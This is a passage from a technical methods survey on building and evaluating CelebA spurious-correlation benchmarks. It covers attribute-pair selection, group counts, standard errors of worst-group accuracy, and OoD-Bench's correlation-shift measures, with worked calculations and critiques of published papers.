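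### Seo and colleagues' test of every ordered pair

Seo and colleagues made the most systematic search for usable pairs. They began with Male as the cue and the other 39 attributes as candidate targets. They dropped seven targets, including Bald, Mustache and Wearing_Necktie, because the smallest group for each had fewer than ten test images. For the remaining 32, they compared a classifier's overall accuracy with its group-balanced accuracy and treated a gap of more than five percentage points as a sign of spurious correlation. By this rule, 26 targets were spuriously correlated with Male, and the exceptions were Attractive, Smiling, Eyeglasses, Black_Hair, High_Cheekbones and Mouth_Slightly_Open.

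A minimum of ten images is very low. For No_Beard, the smallest group is presumably women with beards, and the published scores fit a group of ten. One method averages 33.33% over three runs with a standard deviation of 5.77, which is what runs of 30%, 30% and 40% would give. If so, the classification of a single photograph changes the worst-group score by ten points.

They then took eight attributes (Male, Blond_Hair, Heavy_Makeup, Pale_Skin, Wearing_Lipstick, Young, Double_Chin and Chubby) and tested all 56 ordered pairs. Ordinary training doesn't use the spurious attribute's labels, so one classifier per target is enough, with the test images regrouped for each pair. The gap for a single target varied widely with the spurious attribute. Heavy_Makeup had a large gap when they grouped the images by Male or Wearing_Lipstick, but none by their rule when they grouped them by Young, Double_Chin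 or Chubby. The gap was also asymmetric, since Chubby did have one when Heavy_Makeup was the spurious attribute.

In a similar comparison in *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) report that a standard classifier for Wearing_Lipstick scored 92% on its worst group when the second attribute used to form the groups was High_Cheekbones, 86% when it was Attractive, and only 26% when it was either Heavy_Makeup or Male. The designer's choice of second attribute therefore largely determines whether the classifier counts as robust.

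The five-point rule has a serious weakness because a rare target produces a gap by itself. Suppose a classifier for Chubby, a label that applies to 5.8% of the training images, correctly classifies half of the chubby people and 99% of the others, at the same rates with and without makeup. Its overall accuracy is 96% and its group-balanced accuracy is 74.5%, a gap of more than 21 points even though makeup doesn't affect its predictions.

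Seo and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much this matters. They also trained classifiers with class weighting, which gives the rarer class more weight but doesn't use gender, and with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training directly on the worst group. The table lists group-balanced accuracy with Male as the cue.

| Target | Ordinary training | Class weighting | Group DRO |
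|---|---|---|---|
| Blond_Hair | 80.4% | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Chubby | 67.4% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Double_Chin | 64.6% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Pale_Skin | 71.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

For Pale_Skin, class weighting gives almost all of the improvement that group DRO does, so most of the original gap came from the rarity of the label. For Blond_Hair, it gives about a quarter, and the rest plausibly reflects reliance on gender. The gap for Wearing_Necklace is misleading for a different reason. It is one of the largest, at 30.7 points, but group-balanced accuracy is only 55%, and a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50%. The Wearing_Necklace classifier has barely learned to detect necklaces, so its errors are weak evidence of reliance on gender.

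The rule can also miss real differences. With Attractive, the two groups that break the pattern make up about 30% of the images. If the classifier is equally accurate on both of them, and equally accurate on the two larger groups, the gap is only a fifth of the difference in accuracy between the smaller and larger groups, so that difference could reach 25 points without triggering the rule. A designer screening for pairs should look at the four group accuracies, and compare ordinary training with class weighting before attributing a gap to the cue.

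### Why target and cue are not interchangeable

Rarity may also explain part of the asymmetry between Chubby and Heavy_Makeup, since the measured gap tends to be larger when the target is rare. Seo and colleagues show the effect of swapping target and cue more cleanly with Colored MNIST, where the digit and its colour match in 95% of the training images whichever is the target. A classifier for the digit, with colour as the cue, reached a group-balanced accuracy of 74.5%, while a classifier for colour, with the digit as the cue, reached 99.95%. The difference arises because colour is much easier to learn. On Waterbirds, making the background the target instead of the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 62% to 73%.

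In CelebA, swapping Blond_Hair and Male would make gender the label and hair colour the misleading cue. The four groups would contain the same images, and blond men would still be the rare group. But models favoured gender over blond hair when the two competed, so a model would have little need of the cue. Non-blond hair is also almost uninformative about gender, so the cue would help mainly when the hair is blond. A model might therefore do well on the swapped task and badly on the original even if it were equally robust on both.

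### Bias ratios

Another way to look for pairs is to count labels, which takes less compute because it requires no training. Li and colleagues define the bias ratio as the share of images in a target category that also have a given value of another attribute, P(a|y). They treat gender as a possible bias for age because most young people in CelebA are women and most old people are men. The percentages given above for Young and Male would give ratios of 68% and 61%. For each CelebA attribute, Li and colleagues averaged the ratios of all its possible biases, and they concluded that most of the attributes are biased.

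The survey is useful as a first filter but not for ranking pairs. Under the majority rule that Li and colleagues use for age, Male would not qualify as a bias for Blond_Hair, because most of the non-blond images also show women. The ratio, like any row percentage, also depends on the proportion of women in the dataset.

Their counts are more useful for showing how cues overlap. Of the images labelled young, 43.75% are also labelled female, attractive and wearing lipstick, and 58.28% have at least two of the three. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) tries seven attributes as the cue for Blond_Hair, including Male, No_Beard, Heavy_Makeup and Wearing_Lipstick, and finds gaps between average and worst-group accuracy for some of the seven. Those four attributes divide people in largely the same way, so a poor score on blond people without lipstick may just reflect the poor score on blond men.

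### What "spurious" means

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious attribute in the usual way, as one that is correlated with the label but not causally related to it. In CelebA, the group counts establish the correlation, but the benchmark's designer stipulates that there is no causal relation.

Gender may in fact be one of the causes of hair colour, if more women than men bleach their hair because of what people expect of women. The benchmark needs only the weaker condition from the start of this section, that gender makes no difference to the label once the hair is fixed. An attribute can satisfy either definition and fail the other. Being male is a cause of having a beard, so Male is not spurious for No_Beard under the causal definition, but it meets the weaker condition because a visible beard counts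 as a beard whatever the person's gender. Being male does not make a person younger, so Male is spurious for Young under the causal definition, but it fails the weaker condition because the Young label depends on perceived gender.

Seo and colleagues' formal definition is stricter. It requires that the two attributes have no causal relation and that the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one attribute that remains once the other is known, be close to zero. CelebA's standard pair is far from meeting the entropy condition, since knowing a person's gender only reduces the uncertainty about whether a training image is labelled blond from 0.61 bits to 0.52. They also include No_Beard among the 26 targets they describe as spuriously correlated with gender, despite the requirement that there be no causal relation. In practice, they identify spurious correlations by the accuracy gap, which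 is a property of a trained model and a test set.

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, make the model's behaviour the definition. They call an attribute b biased if changing it alone changes the classifier's prediction t̂ of the target:

P(t̂ | image with b = b₁) ≠ P(t̂ | image with b = b₂)

The two images must differ only in the spurious attribute, so the target has to stay the same. This avoids any claim about what causes hair colour in the world. The requirement is easy to meet for eyeglasses, which an image editor can add or remove, but much harder to meet for gender. An edit hardly changes a face's perceived gender unless it alters the beard, makeup, hair length and jawline, which means changing several attributes at once.

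Fairness researchers have a different reason for not wanting a model to rely on an attribute. Rajabi and colleagues call Male a protected attribute, meaning one on which the law forbids discrimination. A decision based on a protected attribute can be objectionable even when the attribute is truly predictive, whereas relying on a spurious attribute is a problem because its predictive value will not last. Papers on CelebA use the Male labels in both roles. A designer who chooses Male should say which problem the benchmark is about, because a correlation that held everywhere would resolve the concern about spuriousness but not the one about discrimination.

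### What the Male label records

Ramaswamy and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Male stands for sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. They assume it means gender expression as others perceive it, since a labelling company worked from the photographs. Li and Xu say explicitly that by "gender" they mean visually perceived gender, not a person's true identity. Other papers are less careful. Rajabi and colleagues, for example, say that a value of 1 means the image is of a man.

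One objection to that reading is that an annotator's impression can be wrong, and a yes/no label has no place for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Park and He therefore draw conclusions only about the assigned labels, not about the gender identity or biological sex of the people shown. Ramaswamy and colleagues raise an ethical objection. They warn that classifying people by gender, or editing pictures to change it, can reinforce harmful stereotypes, so they illustrate their method with eyeglasses.

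They nevertheless use Male for their main measurements, partly for consistency with the annotations and with earlier papers, while acknowledging that none of the three things the label might mean is binary. There is also a practical reason to use it, since measuring whether a hair-colour classifier fails on blond men requires some label for who counts as a man.

Perceived gender is arguably the more relevant quantity for an attribute-pair benchmark anyway, because a classifier has only the photograph and can use gender only through the visible signs that annotators also relied on. But those signs include hair, which makes the pair Blond_Hair/Male somewhat problematic. If annotators took long blond hair as evidence that a person was a woman, some blond men are mislabeled as women, and those still labeled as men are the most conventionally masculine in appearance.

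## Setting the group counts

Once the pair is chosen, the designer has to decide how many images from each group go into the training set and how many into the test set. For Blond_Hair/Male, blond men are the scarcest group. CelebA has 1,387 training images and 180 test images of them, and Chakraborty and colleagues count another 182 in the validation split (the images for choosing between models). That makes 1,749 in total, compared with 28,234 images of blond women and more than 80,000 of each non-blond group.

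### Scoring each group on the natural split

The simpler recipe is to use the official splits unchanged and report accuracy for each group. The designer makes no choices that could favour one method over another, the model trains on all 1,387 training images of blond men, and the scores are comparable with those in many other papers. But this recipe gives only one strength of correlation, a phi of 0.31, so it cannot show how accuracy changes as the correlation gets stronger.

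Copying errors can occur even here. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) lists 2,880 blond women in the test split, where Chakraborty and colleagues list 2,480. The paper's total of 20,362 test images includes the same extra 400, so a reader can find the mistake by comparing that total with the official 19,962, but not by checking that the groups add up to it.

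For their main CelebA experiments, Yazdan Parast and colleagues keep the natural validation and test splits but balance the training split by hair color, keeping all 24,267 blond images and only 24,267 of the 138,503 non-blond ones. This selects on the target alone, so the odds ratio hardly changes (15.7 instead of 15.4), although phi rises to 0.48. It also introduces label shift, because half the training images are blond but only 13% of the test images are.

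### Subsampling to a chosen correlation

The other recipe draws new environments from the dataset so that the correlation takes whatever value the designer wants. It has four steps.

1. Choose the environment's size N, the share p of blond images, the share q of women and the correlation φ.
2. Solve for the four group counts.
3. Add up what all the environments need from each group. If a group has too few images, multiply every count by the same factor until it has enough.
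4. Assign people to environments, and only then draw images, so that all of a person's images stay in one environment.

The counts in step 2 follow from the definition of phi. With c = φ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)), they are

blond women = N · (pq + c)

blond men = N · (p(1 − q) − c)

non-blond women = N · ((1 − p)q − c)

non-blond men = N · ((1 − p)(1 − q) + c)

Because no count can be negative, φ cannot exceed 0.36 with CelebA's natural shares. A designer who wants a stronger correlation has to change the shares, and most set each attribute's share to one half. The formulas then reduce to N(1 + φ)/4 for each of the two large groups and N(1 − φ)/4 for each of the two small ones.

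Suppose a designer wants two training environments of 20,000 images each, half blond and half women, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8. The environments need 500 and 1,000 blond men, but the official training split has only 1,387. Multiplying every count by 1,387/1,500 reduces each environment to about 18,490 images, with 462 blond men in the first and 924 in the second.

Step 4 matters because a model can do well on test images by recognising an actor whose other photographs were in training. Assigning all of a person's images to the same split makes it harder to match the target counts exactly, so a designer may have to discard a few surplus images.

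Comparing designs requires checking how each paper defines "correlation". *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* labels its environments +90%, +80% and −90%, following Colored MNIST, where "+90%" means that the colour matches the label in 90% of the images. When both labels are equally common and both attribute values are too, a match rate m corresponds to a phi of 2m − 1, so these environments have phis of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. In a reversed environment, the groups that are rare in training become the common ones, so the number of available images from those groups limits its size. At a phi of −0.8, blond men make up 45% of the images, and the 362 in the official validation and test splits would support a test set of only about 800.

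The number of blond men also limits how large the training set can be at a given correlation. The table gives the largest single environment that the official training split allows when half the images show blond people and half show women.

| Phi | Largest environment | Images in each small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,548 | 1,387 |
| 0.5 | 11,096 | 1,387 |
| 0.7 | 18,493 | 1,387 |
| 0.8 | 27,740 | 1,387 |
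| 0.9 | 48,168 | 1,204 |
| 0.99 | 45,990 | 115 |

The supply of blond men limits the dataset's size up to a phi of about 0.89, and the supply of blond women limits it beyond that. Weak correlations therefore require smaller datasets. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) ran into this limit when it subsampled CelebA to reduce its correlation measure r from 0.8 to 0.7. It went no lower because the environments would have become too small for stable training.

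Subsampling can also strengthen a correlation that is weak in the natural data, as *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* did for age and gender. The official test split has 180 blond men, which limits a test set that removes only the association between blond hair and gender, keeping 15% blond and 58% women, to 2,858 images. The other images show 249 blond women, 1,409 non-blond women and 1,020 non-blond men.

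### A worked example: three environments from CelebA

Ye and colleagues built the CelebA part of *OoD-Bench* in this way, with two training environments and a test environment.

| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 11,671 | 11,209 | 362 |
| Blond men | 462 | 924 | 362 |
| Non-blond women | 462 | 924 | 362 |
| Non-blond men | 11,671 | 11,209 | 362 |
| Total | 24,266 | 24,266 | 1,448 |
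| Phi | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | 638 | 147 | 1 |

In all three environments, half the images show blond people and half show women, so there is no label shift or change in the share of women. The two training environments are also the same size and differ only in the association between hair color and gender. In both, this association is much stronger than in the natural data. Both also have two small groups where CelebA has one, because Ye and colleagues use only 1,386 of the 71,629 non-blond women in the official training split.

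CelebA's official split counts explain the odd-looking numbers. The two training environments together contain all 22,880 images of blond women in the official training split. They also contain 1,386 images of blond men, one fewer than the official training split, divided between them in a one-to-two ratio. The 362 images of blond men in the test environment equal the 182 in the official validation split plus the 180 in the official test split. The design uses 1,748 of CelebA's 1,749 images of blond men but only a quarter of the full dataset.

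The counts strongly suggest that the images come from those official splits. If they do, nobody appears in both training and test, because Liu and colleagues divided CelebA by person. But the two training environments share one official split, so a man with ten blond photographs could have three in one environment and seven in the other unless someone took care to prevent it.

The paper's text gives the subset's size as 27,040 images, but the counts in its table add up to 49,980. The table is more credible because its blond counts closely match the official ones.

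The table lists no validation set for CelebA, although Ye and colleagues list one for NICO, a dataset of animals and vehicles that they split similarly. They chose their CelebA models by accuracy on images with the test environment's distribution. All but one of the blond men are already in one of the three environments, so the validation images have to be taken out of those environments or overlap with them, and any taken out of the test environment reduce the 362. A designer should set the validation counts at the same time as the training and test counts.

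### What other designs vary and hold fixed

Other papers have chosen very different group counts for the same attribute pair. The standard errors in the last column are calculated assuming that images are independent and that accuracy on blond men is 80%.

| Design | Training images | Smallest group in training | Phi in training | Blond men in test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural split | 162,770 | 1,387 | 0.31 | 180 | 3.0 points |
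| Ye and colleagues, training 1 | 24,266 | 462 (two groups) | 0.92 | 362 | 2.1 points |
| Shortcut audit, biased set | 10,000 | 25 (two groups) | 0.99 | 250 | 2.5 points |
| Shortcut audit, "balanced" set | 8,874 | 1,374 | 0.15 | 250 | 2.5 points |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues, CelebA* | 10,200 | 100 (two groups) | 0.96 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Delzer and Bender, asymmetric | 800 | 8 | 0.55 | 165 | 3.1 points |

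Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) present the shortcut audit in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They compare a biased model with one trained on balanced data to find the parts of an image that the biased model relies on. Their biased training set has 4,975 images in each large group and 25 in each small one. The balanced set should have had 2,500 in every group, but they found only 1,374 blond men for it. It is therefore smaller than the biased set and only approximately balanced, with 50% of its women blond against 35% of its men. This probably matters little because the contrast between the two models is so large.

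We can also infer from the figure of 1,374 how they divided CelebA. If their 500 validation images and 1,000 test images are spread evenly over the four groups, they include 125 and 250 blond men. Adding these to the 1,374 gives 1,749, the total number of blond men in the dataset. The official test split has only 180 blond men, so at least 70 of the test images come from other splits. Achara and colleagues state that no patient appears in more than one split of their medical datasets, but the statement does not cover CelebA, where the same man may well be in both training and test.

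They also ran a sweep that raised each small group from 25 images to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, while the small groups' combined share rose to 40% of the training set. This lowered phi from 0.99 to 0.2. For CelebA, the last two settings need more images of blond men than the 1,374 available, so the stated counts are possible only if some images repeat. According to the table of largest environments, a sweep that lowers phi to zero with nothing else changing can use at most 5,548 images in every training set.

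Even in an exact sweep, going from 25 to 500 images per small group both weakens the correlation and gives the model twenty times as many examples of blond men. A third training set, with 25 images in each small group and 225 in each large one, would help separate the two effects. Its phi is 0.8, the same as in the 10,000-image set with 500 in each small group. If accuracy on blond men stayed low with this 500-image set, that would suggest that the number of examples matters as well as the correlation, although the smaller set also has fewer images of everyone else.

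CelebA* has 5,000 images in each large group and 100 in each small one. Yazdan Parast and colleagues made it to have two minority groups instead of one, and to avoid the computation needed to run all of CelebA through CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions. The validation and test sets have 100 images per group, so a single photograph changes a group's accuracy by one percentage point. That is precise enough for their comparison, in which worst-group accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, but it would not be for a difference of three or four points.

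To imitate fields such as medicine, where data are scarce, Delzer and Bender use only 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In their symmetric version, two groups have 49% of the images each and the other two have 1% each. In the asymmetric version, non-blond women and non-blond men have 25% each, blond women 49% and blond men 1%. Both versions have the same total, an even split between classes and the same smallest group size, but they differ in the number of small groups and the share of men.

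Under the paper's coding, the two large groups in the symmetric version are non-blond women and blond men, the reverse of the association in CelebA. This may be a mistake in the description, so a reader who wants to reproduce the result should check the code.

In both versions, a 1% group has eight training images and two validation images. Its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it nearly useless for choosing between models. Delzer and Bender intended this difficulty, and they list unreliable model selection among their main findings. Their test set has 20,260 images, but only 165 belong to the minority group. Their watermark task, with Smiling as the target, has 4,850 test images in every group because they could add a watermark to any face.

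With groups this small, the scores also depend on which images are drawn. Twenty-five blond men could include several with unmistakably pale hair, or several photographs of one actor. A designer should repeat the draw a few times and report how much the scores vary between draws, separately from how much they vary between training runs on the same images.

### Leaving a group out

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) remove one group entirely, rather than making it rare. They delete it from the natural training and validation splits but leave the test split unchanged. The test split therefore includes a combination absent from training, although both hair classes and both sexes still occur there. They repeat this for each of the four groups and average the results.

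A model can in principle succeed because three groups can carry enough information about the fourth. Mahajan and colleagues assume that an image's log-probability, apart from a constant for each group, is the sum of one term for hair and one for sex. Under that assumption, a model can calculate the sum for blond men by adding the sums for blond women and non-blond men, then subtracting the sum for non-blond women. This would be impossible if only blond women and non-blond men remained, because hair and sex would then be interchangeable as labels.

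The four deletions produce very different training sets, as the group counts show.

| Deleted group | Training images left | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 161,383 | 0.34 |
| Non-blond women | 91,141 | 0.96 |
| Blond women | 139,890 | −0.10 |
| Non-blond men | 95,896 | −0.21 |

Removing blond men hardly changes the correlation, because there were so few of them. Removing non-blond women makes every woman in the training set blond and raises phi to 0.96. The other two deletions reverse the association. An average over all four deletions therefore mixes a mild change, a large one and two reversals. A designer interested in blond men should report that case separately.

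On this average, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, compared with 52.0% when no group was missing. Group DRO, which cannot give extra weight to a group with no images, fell from 91.0% to 67.8%. The method that Mahajan and colleagues designed for this setting fell less, from 89.0% to 81.8%.

### How precise the test is

If a classifier's true accuracy on some group is A, and the test has n independent images of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

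SE = √(A(1 − A)/n)

For 180 blond men and an accuracy of 80%, this gives 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

The calculation understates the standard error because photographs of the same man are not independent. If a classifier misses an actor's dark blond hair in one picture, it will probably miss it in the next. With m images per man and a correlation ρ between the outcomes for two images of the same man, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

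The number of different men is therefore worth knowing, but the papers discussed here report only the number of images. CelebA's files include an identity number for every image, so a designer can count the distinct identities among the 180. The table shows how much this count matters, assuming the images are spread evenly over the men.

| Different men | Images per man | Standard error, ρ = 0.2 | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 |
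|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 45 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 20 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

An uneven spread would make the errors larger still. A designer can avoid choosing a value for ρ by bootstrapping over people, which involves drawing the men at random with replacement, keeping all the images of each man drawn, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating this many times. The standard deviation of the resulting accuracies estimates the standard error.

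Published error bars usually show variation across training runs scored on the same test images. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.4 ± 0.1 on CelebA for its method and 89.0 ± 0.7 for group DRO. These ranges leave out the uncertainty about which blond men happen to be in the test split. If blond men are the worst group, the sampling error at 91.4% accuracy is about 2.1 points even if the images are independent, and the gap between the two methods is about four photographs.

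Both methods are tested on the same photographs, so the fair comparison is over the images on which they disagree. Suppose only the first method is right on twelve images and only the second is right on eight. The first then leads by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so its lead could easily disappear with a different set of blond men.

Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate downward. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on all four groups of the test environment that Ye and colleagues built, with 362 images in each, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 78% because of chance variation. The bias shrinks when one group is much harder than the rest, as blond men are under ordinary training. It matters more for robust methods, which tend to bring the group accuracies closer together.

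A standard error of one point at 80% accuracy would take 1,600 independent test images of blond men, leaving 149 for training and validation. Rotating the test set avoids this. The designer divides the people in CelebA into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the one part left out of its training. All 1,749 images then contribute to the estimate, but this requires five training runs, and the score measures the training method rather than any single model.

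## Measuring how large the shift is

The group counts show how strongly blond hair is associated with gender in each environment. To compare CelebA with other benchmarks, a designer needs a single number for how much that association changes between training and test, ideally one that doesn't require labels for the spurious attribute. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues propose one number for diversity shift and another for correlation shift.

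### The two formulas

Ye and colleagues assume that training and test data share a labelling rule, so the same hair gets the same label in both. They also assume that there is no label shift.

Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a value of the features that don't determine the label. Call S the set of values that occur in only one environment and T the set that occur in both. The two measures are

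D_div(p,q) = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor(p,q) = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

The sum over y adds up how much the probability of each label y, given the feature, differs between the environments. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either environment. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

When the feature is a labelled attribute, the integral becomes a sum that anyone can work out by hand. Take gender as z, and compare the first CelebA training environment in *OoD-Bench* with its balanced test set. Women and men each make up half of both, so S is empty, D_div is zero and the square root is 0.5. In training, 11,671 of the 12,133 women are blond, so P(blond|female) is 0.962, against 0.5 in the test set. The difference is 0.462 for each label, and the men mirror the women:

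D_cor = ½ · [0.5 · (0.462 + 0.462) + 0.5 · (0.462 + 0.462)] ≈ 0.46

The second training environment gives 0.42, and pooling both training environments gives 0.44. When both attributes split evenly in each of the environments being compared, as they do here, the formula reduces to half the difference between the two phi coefficients. The value is then at most 0.5 for a balanced test set, and it reaches 1 only if a perfect correlation is completely reversed. CelebA's official training and test splits give about 0.02.

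The assumption about label shift matters a great deal for CelebA. Suppose 15% of each gender is blond in the training set and 50% of each gender is blond in the test set. Hair colour and gender are independent in both sets, but the formula still gives 0.35. Reweighting the images so that the two labels count equally in each environment corrects this. When the official training split is compared with a test set of four equal groups, reweighting lowers the result from 0.36 to 0.23, so label shift accounted for more than a third of the raw figure.

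### Estimating the shift without attribute labels

For most datasets nobody knows which features changed. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to find them, in four steps.

1. Train a network to guess which environment an image came from, given the image and its label. One part of the network reduces the image to eight numbers, and another combines these with the label. Each training batch represents the environments and the labels equally.
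2. Fit smooth densities to the eight numbers by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up. This gives p̂ for training, q̂ for test and ŵ for both together.
3. Draw 10,000 points from ŵ. A point counts towards diversity shift if p̂ or q̂ is below 10⁻¹² there, and towards correlation shift if both are above 5 × 10⁻⁴.
4. For each kind of shift, add up the quantity inside the integral at the points that count, dividing each value by ŵ to correct for where the points came from. Then divide the total by all 10,000 points, so that a point that doesn't count adds zero to the average. Bayes' rule supplies p(y|z) from a separate density for each label.

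The table gives their estimates, with the later figures from the project's code page. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the object-recognition dataset ImageNet.

| Dataset | Diversity, original paper | Correlation, original paper | Correlation, recalibrated | Correlation, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
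| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.06 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.10 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |

The recalibrated column keeps the original formula but adjusts the thresholds for each dataset, so that two samples from the same distribution give a value near zero. For the last column, Ye and colleagues replaced the formula itself in a revised version called OoD-Bench+. Its diversity and correlation shift add up to the squared Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of label and feature, which for a discrete feature is

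H² = 1 − Σ over y and z of √(p(y,z) · q(y,z))

CelebA's value fell from 0.29 to 0.17, but the two figures are on different scales, so the drop is no evidence that its shift is smaller than people thought. A paper that quotes a value has to name the formula and the calibration. ImageNet-V2 changed most, from 0.49 to 0.06. It has only ten images per class, too few to fit a density for each class, so Ye and colleagues also merged its 1,000 classes into 400 for the last column. The original paper took the 0.49 as a sign of substantial correlation shift in realistic data, but 0.06 gives little support for that.

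### Why the estimates miss the hand values

For three of these datasets, the next table uses group counts or match rates to compare the pooled training environments with the test environment.

| Dataset | Original formula, by hand | Original estimate | New formula, by hand | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| NICO | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

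In NICO, the spurious attribute is the setting of the photograph, such as snow or grass, and its association with animals and vehicles nearly reverses at test time. NICO's correlation shift is about twice CelebA's when calculated by hand, but slightly lower than CelebA's when measured with the original estimator. One likely reason is that the network has trouble learning the settings from about 4,000 photographs, and the estimator can't measure a change in a feature the network hasn't learned.

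CelebA's shortfall under the original formula may arise because the network also extracts hair colour, whereas the formula covers only features that don't determine the label. The network could even extract a single feature for "blond man or non-blond woman", since such images make up about 6% of the training environments and half of the test set. Half of the images with this feature are blond in both training and test, so p(y|z) doesn't change and the original formula gives zero. A network whose eight numbers mix this feature with plain gender would give something between zero and 0.44. The Hellinger distance compares joint distributions, so it detects the shift in either feature and gives 0.14 for both. That fits the better agreement for CelebA in the last two columns, though with an error of 0.06 the agreement could be due to chance.

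The thresholds also lower the estimate, because points with a density between 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻⁴ count towards neither kind of shift. How many points this excludes depends on how tightly the features cluster. If the eight numbers were independent and normally distributed, the density would exceed the upper threshold at only about one point in 7,600. Trained features evidently cluster much more tightly than that, but a threshold that suits one dataset may exclude most of the points in another. Recalibration addresses this problem.

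Even so, the estimator follows a known shift when the feature is simple. Ye and colleagues varied the association between colour and digit in the Colored MNIST test set, kept the training set fixed, and obtained estimates of 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. If their setting is a match rate, the exact values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are in the right order, but the nonzero ones are 10% to 20% too low. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06 over the same range.

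Estimates also vary with the network and its training. With one network on Colored MNIST, estimates from five data splits ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. For correlation shift alone, estimates average 0.79 with the smallest network and 0.64 with the largest, a difference of about six standard errors. Ye and colleagues conclude from t-tests that the choice of network makes no significant difference, but their published p-values match those obtained by pooling the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all near zero. Pooling inflates the spread within each network and hides the differences between them. *ODD* (2025), which uses a similar classifier to estimate how much two datasets overlap, likewise finds that the result depends on the classifier's training settings and input features.

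Some estimates exceed 1, the maximum the definitions allow. The estimated diversity shift of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, is 1.07 ± 0.80, and one run on PACS reached 2.68. If ŵ were exactly the average of p̂ and q̂, no sampled point could contribute more than 1, so the mean couldn't exceed 1 either. But the estimator fits the three densities separately, so ŵ can be far too small at some points, and dividing by it produces huge terms. With calibrated thresholds, the Camelyon17 estimate is 0.96 ± 0.19.

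For an attribute pair, the designer knows both attributes and can calculate the shift from the declared spurious attribute exactly by hand, without the estimator. The estimator is still worth running to search for undeclared features, but a low value is only weak evidence that there are none.

### Measuring a model's exposure to the shift

Both formulas describe data, and neither indicates how much a particular model would suffer. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* proposes a measure for that, conditional spurious variation (CSV). Write L(y,a) for the model's average loss on the group with label y and spurious attribute a. Then

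CSV(f) = Σ_y P(y) · [max over a of L(y,a) − min over a of L(y,a)]

For CelebA, this measure is the gap in loss between women and men within each hair class, averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size. Computing it requires only data from the training distribution with attribute labels.

CSV limits how far performance can move under correlation shift. Let Q be any test distribution with the same label shares as the training distribution P and the same kind of images within each group. The paper proves that

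|R_Q − R_train| ≤ |R_P − R_train| + CSV(f)

where R_train is the average loss on the training images and R_P and R_Q are the expected losses under P and Q. The first term on the right is the ordinary gap between training images and new images of the same kind. The second covers every possible change in how the spurious attribute goes with the label.

The paper's CelebA results can be used to calculate CSV with error rate as the loss. A model trained with equal sampling of the two hair classes correctly classified 91.3% of non-blond women, 97.5% of non-blond men, 91.0% of blond women and 62.2% of blond men. The gap between women and men is 6.2 points for non-blond hair and 28.8 points for blond hair. Weighting these gaps by CelebA's natural shares of 85% non-blond and 15% blond gives a CSV of 9.6 points. With those shares fixed, accuracy would be lowest on a test set where everyone non-blond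 is a woman and everyone blond is a man. It would be 6.6 points lower than on the natural mixture, which is within the bound. A test set of only blond men would lower accuracy by 31 points, but the bound doesn't apply there because the blond share has changed.

A small CSV doesn't imply good accuracy. A classifier that labels everyone non-blond has a CSV of zero, since it fails equally on blond women and blond men. In the same results, group DRO has a CSV of about 0.3 points and a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. The paper's own method, which penalises CSV during training, has a higher CSV of 1.7 points but also a higher worst-group accuracy of 91.8%.

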